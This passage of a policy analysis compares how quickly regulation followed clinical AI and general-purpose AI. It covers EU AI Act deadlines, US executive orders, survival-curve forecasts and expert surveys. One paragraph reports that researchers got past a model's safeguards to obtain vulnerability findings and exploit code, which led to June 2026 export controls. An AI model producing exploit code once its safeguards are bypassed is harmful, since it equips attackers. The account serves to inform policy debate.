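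*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that half of new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, came within seven years of a drug's introduction. The same research put a drug's chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn at 20% over 25 years. The seven-year median therefore describes only the minority of drugs that received a new boxed warning, and it leaves out the open cases.

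*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 and reports a median of 2.2 years from approval to the FDA's first safety action. That median appears to include only the 36 drugs that had a safety action, and for a quarter of those the action came more than 3.8 years after approval. Counting the other 16 drugs would lengthen the median by more than a year, because it took about 3.8 years for half of all 52 drugs to have a safety action.

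Outside medicine, *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) records when countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and when they made drivers wear seatbelts. How early a country acted on one of these was not strongly related to how early it acted on another, and richer countries were often no quicker. The study does not measure lags from widespread use, so it can't be pooled with the clinical cases. But it weakens the idea that each government has a characteristic speed, and applying an American lag from one technology to another depends on that idea.

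## Rules for general-purpose AI since November 2022

The regulation of general-purpose AI also gives little support to the idea that each government acts at a characteristic speed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models three days after their release. Congress has passed no law on the safety of general-purpose models in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

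### When half of Americans were using it

Chatbot use generates no billing codes, so the adoption date has to come from surveys. The closest match to the clinical measure is a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2025). In other surveys, the Pew Research Center asked adults whether they had ever used ChatGPT, Gallup asked employees about AI at work, and the Census Bureau asked firms about AI use in the previous two weeks. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asked people about the previous three months.

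| Survey | Who and what it counts | Share | When use reached 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | Americans aged 18 to 64 using generative AI | 44.6% in August 2024, 54.6% in August 2025 | About February 2025 |
| Pew | American adults who have ever used ChatGPT | 18% in July 2023, 34% in early 2025 | After early 2025 |
| Gallup | American employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 21% in 2023, 40% in mid-2025, 50% in early 2026 | About February 2026 |
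| Census Bureau | American firms using AI | Under 4% in late 2023, about 9% in mid-2025, about 18% at the end of 2025 | After 2025 |
| Eurostat | People in the EU aged 16 to 74 using generative AI | 32.7% in 2025 | After 2025 |

The calculations below use mid-February 2025, when half of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, as estimated by linear interpolation. Most hospitals had generative AI by about the same time, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the hospital surveys measure adoption by institutions rather than by people.

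Measuring use among workers instead would move the date a year later, and measuring it among firms would give no date. Gallup's threshold is low, since it counts someone who opens a chatbot three times a year. In the St. Louis survey, 37.4% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2025. The Census figure roughly doubled in late 2025, partly because the bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any part of the business. The Census figure also gives a firm of three people the same weight as one with 300,000.

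### Voluntary, binding and enforced measures

A voluntary measure depends on companies' agreement, while a binding one creates a legal duty. In the table, "enforced" means that an authority has used the measure against a named company. The adoption date is for the United States, so the last column is blank for measures elsewhere.

| Date | Measure | Kind | Months after ChatGPT's release | Months after majority use |
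|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority acts against ChatGPT | Enforced | 4 | |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments to the White House | Voluntary | 8 | −19 |
| August 2023 | China's rules for public generative AI services | Binding | 9 | |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Binding in part | 11 | −16 |
| August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models | Binding | 32 | |
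| January 2026 | California's frontier AI law | Binding | 37 | 11 |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump's executive order | Voluntary | 42 | 16 |
| June 12, 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Enforced | 42 | 16 |
| August 2026 | EU power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Binding | 44 | |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary | 46 | 19 |
| None by December 2026 | Federal statute on the safety of general-purpose models | Open case | at least 48 | at least 21 |

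The first enforced measure came before any voluntary commitment. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until April 28. The authority acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so it did not need a new law.

### Biden's order and California's law

By the table's dates, a binding federal check came 16 months before majority use. Biden's order of October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, an emergency statute, to make developers report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model then on the market had used that many. The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes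 these as the two main ways the order regulated companies.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, after 448 days and about four weeks before the adoption date. The reporting duty no longer existed when half of working-age Americans were using generative AI, so the −16 in the table is arithmetically correct but misleading about oversight. The first binding American measure to take effect after majority use was a state law.

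California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed a milder one, SB 53, exactly a year later. Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) lists that order among several signs that the administration was resisting anything it thought might slow AI development.

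### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, among other changes, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Lawmakers adopted the Act on June 13, 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They could move that quickly partly because they already had a bill to amend.

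The EU's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could not fine developers until August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. About a third of people in the EU were using generative AI when the duties began, so the rules probably came before most people there used it.

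In 2026 the EU amended the Act, which had been in force for two years.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
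| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). European Parliament Research dates adoption to May 29, 2026, but this is probably a mistake for June 29. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records the Parliament's vote on June 16 and the Council's decision on June 29. The regulation is dated July 8, and the law firm Steptoe (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start.

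The European Union gave two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would apply the rules. The first reason is credible. In May 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies for standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both deadlines. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the law, and without one it has to work out what the law requires. The missed deadlines are also a reason to doubt the new dates. For general-purpose models, the Commission has not yet requested any standards and points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

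Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and only buy Brussels time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the burden remains. People who want stronger oversight object instead that high-risk systems can stay on the market for longer without meeting the Act's requirements.

For medical AI, the delay also postpones a duty that American regulators have never imposed. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. For AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, the high-risk rules now start in August 2028. Products already on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore install a program for reading scans in 2030 that is exempt because its maker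 sold the first copy in 2027. The Commission may also exempt medical devices from particular requirements where existing device law protects patients equally well.

The amendment weakened one rule already in force. Since February 2025, the rule had required organizations that use AI, including hospitals, to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

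### The June 2026 orders

American policy changed direction after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The White House drafted an order that would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports that the White House pulled this draft on May 21, after the president reportedly worried about competition with China. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, which shortened the window to 30 days. The order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The law and national security publication Lawfare attributes that disclaimer to a dispute over whether voluntary review would stay voluntary.

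Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to deny both to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, including American users.

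The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, some of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have little to compare with the company's account.

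The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the decision. The controls lasted 18 days, slightly longer than the two weeks in that title.

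On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, makes a similar case, but it is not independent support because Conner also wrote the think tank's article.

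"Licensing" is a strong word for one order and one request, especially as the administration had not published its framework by mid-October, and a company can't apply for a license without knowing the conditions. But any developer that saw Anthropic's models disappear has good reason to wait for approval. If developers do wait, general-purpose models are moving from the ungated group of tools toward the gated one. The lag for the most capable models then becomes negative, meaning that oversight comes before release, as it does for devices that the FDA authorizes.

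Some critics of fast action without a settled procedure also accept that the government may need to block models. The Center for American Progress says the restrictions may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants the government to have this power, under a transparent process set by statute. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, written the day after the order, Hendrix (2026) treated it as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system.

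The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is again voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors a month before they know the standards.

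### Legislation in years, executive action in days

| Measure | Counted from | Counted to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 21, 2021 | Adoption, June 13, 2024 | 1,149 |
| California's frontier AI law | Introduction of the vetoed bill, February 7, 2024 | Signature of the second bill, September 29, 2025 | 600 |
| EU amendment postponing the high-risk rules | Proposal, November 19, 2025 | Date of the regulation, July 8, 2026 | 231 |
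| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Release, November 30, 2022 | Order, March 30, 2023 | 120 |
| Trump's June order | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | Signature, June 2, 2026 | 33 to 62 |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Release, June 9, 2026 | Order, June 12, 2026 | 3 |

The European Union took about a fifth as long to postpone part of the Act as it had taken to adopt it. The amendment was much narrower, and lawmakers had to pass it by August 2, or the high-risk rules would have applied without the standards.

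*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Several measures that Congress enacted took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The three named examples took 664, 445 and 435 days.

These three measures are a poor guide to how long a law on general-purpose models would take. The slowest concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service that might cover machine learning. The second provides AI training for government purchasing staff, and the third deals with systems used against human trafficking. None regulates a developer, and a bill that did would face much more opposition. The study reports no median, and its examples leave out bills that Congress never passed.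 The three figures are therefore better treated as a low estimate for contested legislation.

Hung and colleagues compare these times with the less than 100 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. At that pace, a company would release at least six new versions in 664 days. They also found that 123 of the 684 documents mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, and only 40 of those described specific measures in any detail. They used a language model to classify the documents and excluded general laws that also apply to AI.

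The comparison makes executive action look faster than it was because it leaves out the years spent passing the laws that agencies relied on. Italy's regulator could act within 120 days because the EU had adopted its privacy regulation in 2016, and the Commerce Department could act within three because Congress had passed an export-control statute in 2018. Neither law was written for chatbots. Executive agencies were fast where an older law gave them a power they could stretch to cover the new problem.

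### How long the measures lasted

| Measure | Days in force | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | 448 | Trump revoked it on his first day in office |
| EU duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 540 | The 2026 amendment replaced it with a weaker duty |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 29 | OpenAI added privacy controls |
| Export controls on Anthropic | 18 | Anthropic added a new safeguard |
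| EU high-risk rules | 0 | The 2026 amendment postponed them |

In the Italian and Anthropic cases, the authorities withdrew their restrictions after the companies had addressed the complaint, which is how a temporary restriction should end. Biden's order and the EU's duty on staff, however, ended because governments changed their minds. The American government also changed its mind about its transparency rule for predictive tools in hospitals.

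Biden's order and the export controls, the two binding federal measures aimed at the testing or release of general-purpose models, were in force for a combined 466 of the 1,466 days from ChatGPT's release to December 5, 2026, or roughly 32%. Since use reached a majority in February 2025, they have been in force for 18 of 658 days, or about 3%, and on those days the controls applied to two models from one company.

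## Using clinical lags to forecast the governance of general-purpose AI

The record of short-lived measures does not settle how long the United States is likely to go without a lasting rule on general-purpose models. Forecasters can take a starting probability from the clinical cases, then raise or lower it based on other evidence.

### From survival curve to probability

The survival curve for the ten clinical waits gives the share of checks that had not arrived at each point after majority use, and 1 minus that share is the probability that a check has arrived by then. Half of working-age Americans were using generative AI by mid-February 2025, so counting forward from then gives each horizon a calendar date.

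| Time after majority use | Date | Share still waiting | Probability that a check has arrived | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | February 2026 | 0.80 | 20% | 0% to 45% |
| 24 months | February 2027 | 0.70 | 30% | 2% to 58% |
| 36 months | February 2028 | 0.56 | 44% | 11% to 77% |

The intervals are too narrow, because the ten waits come from only three tools.

These probabilities are probably too high as forecasts of a binding rule, because five of the six completed waits ended with a study or voluntary guidance. The 36-month probability also depends heavily on the sixth wait, which ended with the transparency rule for predictive tools. That wait is exactly 3.0 years only because the adoption date for predictive AI is the midpoint of a three-year range. If that date were a month earlier, the probability at 36 months would be 30%.

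A forecaster in December 2026 also knows that Congress has passed no statute on the safety of general-purpose models in the nearly 22 months since majority use. The curve stands at 0.70 now and at 0.56 in February 2028, so the chance that the wait continues until then is 0.56/0.70, or 80%. The chance of a rule in the next 14 months is therefore about 20%.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

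The first horizon has passed, but the second is ten weeks away, so its results below are provisional and assume nothing changes before then. The scores count only measures that took effect after majority use, because the curve also leaves out earlier ones.

| What counts as a binding rule | In place by 12 months? | In place by 24 months? | Score of the clinical curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal statute on the safety of general-purpose models | No | No | 0.065 |
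| Any federal order that binds a developer | No | Yes, the June 2026 export controls | 0.265 |
| Any binding rule, including a state's | Yes, California's law | Yes | 0.565 |

The accuracy of the same forecast depends on what counts as a rule. The forecast is good if only an act of Congress counts, but under other definitions it is either slightly worse than always answering 50% or very poor.

Even that success is weak evidence. If the curve were exactly right, there would still have been a 70% chance of seeing no rule in the first 24 months. Someone certain that Congress would never act would have put that chance at 100%. The absence of a rule so far therefore favors that view over the curve by a ratio of only 10 to 7.

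### Which past cases to use

The pooled curve mixes gated and ungated tools, and a forecaster could reasonably object that general-purpose AI resembles only one of them.

For gated devices, the binding rule is the FDA's authorization, which comes before sale, so a forecaster using them would give a 100% chance that a binding rule is in place at every horizon. For ungated hospital tools, there are four relevant waits: the wait for a binding rule and the wait for a monitoring duty, each for predictive and generative AI. None had ended by 24 months. Only two had been open long enough to count at 36 months, and one of them had ended, which gives 50%. That figure varies between 0% and 50% depending on where in its range the adoption date for predictive AI is set.

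| Reference class | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | Score if only a statute counts | Score if any federal order counts | Score if state rules count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated devices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Ungated hospital tools | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two classes are opposites, so the score cannot be used to tell which one general-purpose AI resembles until someone decides what counts as a rule. For most of its history, general-purpose AI has been closer to the ungated tools, because companies could release a model without permission. That has been less clear for the most capable American models since June 2026.

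The measures taken since 2022 divide more cleanly by whether the authority already had a law it could use, so both classes may be wrong.

| Legal basis | Measure | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Italy's order against ChatGPT | 4 |
| Existing law | Biden's executive order | 11 |
| Existing law | Export controls on Anthropic | 42 |
| New law | EU duties on general-purpose models | 32 |
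| New law | California's frontier AI law | 37 |
| New law | Federal statute | at least 48 |

The median lag is 11 months where an existing law was enough and 37 months where legislators had to pass a new one. The actual gap is wider, because the models that the export controls covered had been on the market for only three days.

*Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study from George Washington University, compares how American regulators handled gene therapies and automated vehicles. Gene therapies, including those that use CRISPR gene editing, fitted the FDA's existing pathway for testing new drugs in patients. Automated vehicles were harder to place because federal agencies regulate vehicle safety, states license drivers, and both maintain the roads, and a self-driving car falls under all of these regimes. This problem is worse for general-purpose AI because people use it in every sector.

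This division is weak because it leaves out powers that nobody used. In 2022 the FDA interpreted its rules to mean that software that warned of sepsis was a device, but hospitals kept using Epic's model, which the FDA had not authorized. *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (MedCity News, 2026) reports that the FDA first cleared a continuous AI monitor for sepsis in May 2026, and that the clearance went to a different company, Bayesian Health. That was about eight years after Epic released its model. Having an existing power lets a government act quickly but does not ensure that it will.

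### Rules that end

Because a survival curve can only fall, the forecast probability of a rule can only rise. The record of general-purpose AI did not follow that pattern. Biden's order was in force 12 and 24 months after ChatGPT's release, but not at 36 months. Applying the clinical probabilities to those dates would have put the highest probability on the only date without a federal rule and given a Brier score of 0.44. This is a loose use of the curve, which starts at majority use rather than at release.

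One correction is to model repeal as well as arrival. The curve's 44% at 36 months corresponds to a constant chance of arrival of about 0.19 a year. The two federal rules aimed at AI models, Biden's order and the transparency rule for hospital tools, will have lasted 448 and 726 days when the second ends on December 28. Two endings in 3.2 years make a repeal rate of about 0.62 a year. If *a* is the arrival rate and *r* the repeal rate, the probability that a rule is in force after *t* years is

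a / (a + r) × (1 − e^(−(a + r)t))

| Time after majority use | A rule has arrived | A rule is in force, allowing for repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18% | 13% |
| 24 months | 32% | 19% |
| 36 months | 44% | 22% |

At these rates the probability never exceeds about 24%. Two repeals are too few to estimate a rate with confidence, and both repealed rules came from the executive branch. Statutes are much harder to remove. Congress, for example, took 38 years to update its 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals. The correction is therefore reasonable for agency rules and executive orders but too large for an act of Congress. It also would not have fixed the forecast above, whose main error was giving a low probability to an order that came within a year.

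### Faster adoption

The curve also assumes that the lag after majority use doesn't depend on how quickly a tool spread. Mammography software reached majority use seven years after approval, while general-purpose AI reached it about 2.2 years after ChatGPT's release.

Suppose rules take a fixed time from a product's release, say the six and a half years between Epic's sepsis model and the transparency rule. A tool that takes seven years to reach majority use would then have its rule half a year before reaching it, while a tool that takes 2.2 years would have its rule 4.3 years after. On this assumption, the probability of a federal rule by February 2028 is close to zero rather than 44%, because six and a half years after ChatGPT's release is the middle of 2029.

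The opposite assumption is that fast adoption attracts attention and so speeds up the response. The EU finished its AI Act about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but it already had a bill to amend. In hospitals, the same Joint Commission document provided professional guidance on both generative and predictive AI. It came 0.7 years after majority use of generative AI and 3.7 years after majority use of predictive AI, so the shorter lag is not evidence of a quicker response. The clinical cases therefore give little reason to expect faster adoption to speed up oversight. A forecaster who expects legislation to take about as long as before should lower the curve's probabilities.

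### Medicine as a best case

Oversight trails the use of AI in medicine even though medicine has an expert regulator that reviews products before sale, professionals who can lose their licenses, and courts that award damages for malpractice. Some readers will therefore expect longer lags in hiring, finance or education.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, provides some support. Rost graded six ways of governing AI from "failing" to "strong" on six criteria drawn from political theory. The six included sentencing software in American courts, the FDA's device rules, the EU AI Act and the voluntary commitments of AI companies. Rost rated the FDA "strong" on accountability because it collects information, hears arguments in public and can order changes or withdraw a product. Rost called the voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six.

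These grades are one person's judgment, as Rost acknowledges. The sample also cannot show whether the companies' commitments are weak because the models are so capable or because the companies designed the commitments that way. The FDA's grade rests partly on its adverse-event database, in which only about 6% of authorized AI devices had a matching report. A regulator with every formal power can still receive little information about this kind of product.

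The larger problem is that much of medical AI lies outside the regime that makes medicine a best case. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that AI in medicine, unlike drugs, has no single regulatory pathway, and that a chatbot offering mental health support can reach millions of people without anyone having shown that it is safe. By the account in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and care providers had installed Epic's sepsis tool since 2017, with no central system for reporting problems. (Other sources date the release to 2018.)

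Licensing and liability still apply to the clinicians who use such tools, a real advantage over most sectors. But neither made hospitals test their models. In 2024, more than a quarter of the hospitals with predictive AI had not tested most of it for accuracy. For ungated tools, medicine is probably a typical case with good records rather than a best case. Lags elsewhere could be longer, but the clinical evidence doesn't show by how much. General-purpose AI also had binding rules in the EU before most people there were using it, which suggests that oversight can arrive sooner than it has in medicine.

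### Slow uptake as time to prepare

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions will usually have time to adapt to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting and spreading those products, and argue that each stage has a speed limit. Safety is one of these limits. Prospect reports that their evidence includes hospital models for conditions such as sepsis, which often failed when used on real patients.

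The companion newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. It distinguishes deployment, which gives people access to a tool, from diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. A majority of American doctors reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

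The claims data for authorized devices fit this account well. HeartFlow's test and the diabetic eye test spread slowly even after they had billing codes. Generative AI fits it less well, since most American hospitals had some within about two years. *The Deployment Has Already Happened*, an essay on clinical AI, reports that the hospital chain Providence launched 12 of Epic's AI tools in April 2026 alone and that Banner Health gave 55,000 employees a chatbot built on Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these examples show deployment rather than use. In the randomized trial at UCLA, doctors with an ambient tool used it in only about a third of their visits.

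But their own example of the thinking models shows that a barrier can disappear suddenly. Use of those models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses a model for the user.

Institutions may not use the time that slow adoption gives them. Mammography software took seven years to reach majority use. Researchers could have run a large outcome study in that time, but the first one appeared two years after that. Slow uptake helpfully limited the number of patients exposed in the meantime, but it did not bring the checks forward.

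Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the argument themselves. Attackers can use AI to break into computers without first reorganizing an institution such as a hospital. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue instead that society can build up its defenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's sharpest critics think their framework will stop applying. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough that the usual limits no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better models cannot remove the main limits, which are outside the AI, in organizations and laws. By November 2026 they were taking the possibility of self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)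 announced a nonprofit that will run the tests, and reported that expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They expect AI to do much better on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, than on open-ended ones.

A three-year lag is harmless in one view but could be decisive in the other. The clinical record can't settle this disagreement, since no medical tool has ever improved itself.

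### A few companies that a government can order

There are thousands of hospitals, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Six agreed to the deadlines under the White House accord. A government can stop one of them by letter, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic within three days. On this reading, the clinical lags are irrelevant to frontier AI because they mostly measure how long it takes to reach many scattered users.

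Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written before President Trump signed the June order, they observe that such measures are tempting because they need only the executive branch. But improving society's defenses requires Congress to find money and many agencies to cooperate, which the federal government does badly.

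Critics object that controlling AI through a few companies would not work for long. Models whose weights anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so an order to those companies delays access to a dangerous capability for months at most. To delay it longer, the government would have to restrict open models as well, and then perhaps research. Critics also point to encryption software, which the government tried to restrict, even opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended those restrictions.

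A few months can still help if defenders use them to fix the weaknesses the model has found. The objection applies most strongly to relying on orders alone, which few people propose.

A second difficulty is willingness to act. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls asked different questions, so the range partly reflects wording. Trump nonetheless argued that "whoever wins AI, wins," and his administration rejected calls for a slowdown.

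That reasoning is an example of the problem that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) analyzes, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. The paper compares the conditions for cooperation on AI with those for past agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and finds them less favorable for AI on most of eight dimensions. These ratings are one author's qualitative judgment. The argument applies more to rival countries than to companies within one country, since a government can order domestic companies to stop, but a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason not to.

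Having few developers therefore lets a government act faster once it has decided to. But the clinical lags also include the time it takes to decide, and the June episode provides no evidence that governments now decide on lasting rules any faster. The clinical curve is a poor guide to temporary orders on a particular model, where a forecaster should expect action within days or weeks of an alarming discovery.

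### When waiting is worth it

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, disputes the assumption that regulators need to close a lag. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that could build a factory now or next year may gain by waiting, because it can learn whether customers want the product. A regulator that waits can likewise still act later, with better information.

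An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose an AI tool is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and nobody will know which for three years. If the tool is harmful, a rule adopted immediately provides 10 units of benefit, and each year of delay reduces that by 2. If the tool is harmless, a permanent rule does 8 units of harm.

| Policy | If harmful | If harmless | Average |
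|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now, never repealed | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Wait three years, then act only if harmful | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Rule now, repealed after three years if harmless, at a cost of 2 a year | 10 | −6 | 2 |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule in this example, but its advantage disappears if the government can repeal a mistaken rule. The advantage also shrinks as the answer takes longer to arrive. If the answer takes four years, waiting is no better than a permanent rule, and if it takes five, waiting is worth nothing.

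The American government has repealed its AI rules quickly, which weakens the case for waiting before issuing an executive order. The case for waiting is stronger for statutes, which can stay in force after the science behind them is out of date. Companies also can't recover what they spent complying with a rule that is later withdrawn.

Outside researchers took three years to test Epic's sepsis model, which would be soon enough in this example, but the ten years between majority use of mammography software and adequate evidence would be too long. An option to wait is valuable only if someone is gathering the information, and in medicine, manufacturers still have no general duty to gather it.

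Rinehart also argues that the government isn't really absent. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, besides the laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product recalls. A lag measured only to a new AI statute misses existing laws that regulators can already use, as Italy did when it applied privacy law to ChatGPT. But a large number of documents offers little protection if agencies don't apply them. For extreme risks, Rinehart suggests that detection is more important than prevention. This supports monitoring duties, which have been the slowest check to arrive in medicine.

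### What experts expected

Few researchers have asked experts to forecast the governance of AI rather than its abilities. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) did so in *Governing rapid technological change*, using a policy Delphi, an anonymous survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements. In 2024 they invited 203 people, mostly from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

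| Statement | Likely or very likely | Neutral | Unlikely or very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 18% | 0% |
| Governments will severely restrict larger and more capable models in the next few years because of safety | 9% | 41% | 46% |
| Strong instruments of global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 36% | 37% |
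| The EU AI Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 34% | 43% | 24% |

The 81% is 18 of 22 people, and almost all respondents thought the outcome undesirable. This is a clear consensus among a small group that included only two people from industry in that round. The statement can't be scored as right or wrong because it doesn't specify what "keep up" means. One participant objected that the lag is "an old argument and not universally true", since rules like the EU's data protection law apply to new technologies without naming them.

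The statement on restricting models is easier to check. Ojanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that events had confirmed the panel's doubts. Six months later, in June, the American government restricted two models for 18 days. Whether this counts as severe restriction depends on the definition, as with the clinical curve. Treating the survey's 9% as a probability, which is a generous reading, gives a Brier score of 0.01 if the June restriction doesn't count and 0.83 if it does.

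The panel agreed most strongly on enforcement. When asked what would keep the EU's rules adaptable, 84% rated resources for the authorities as important. Fewer said the same of the drafting choices that EU lawmakers usually stress, such as defining AI without reference to a particular technology. The EU later postponed its high-risk rules, partly because member states had not set up their authorities, which suggests the panel was right. A forecast that covers only when a law is passed would miss delays in enforcing it.

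There is a better record to examine for forecasts of AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself. Most had underestimated AI progress.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
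|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
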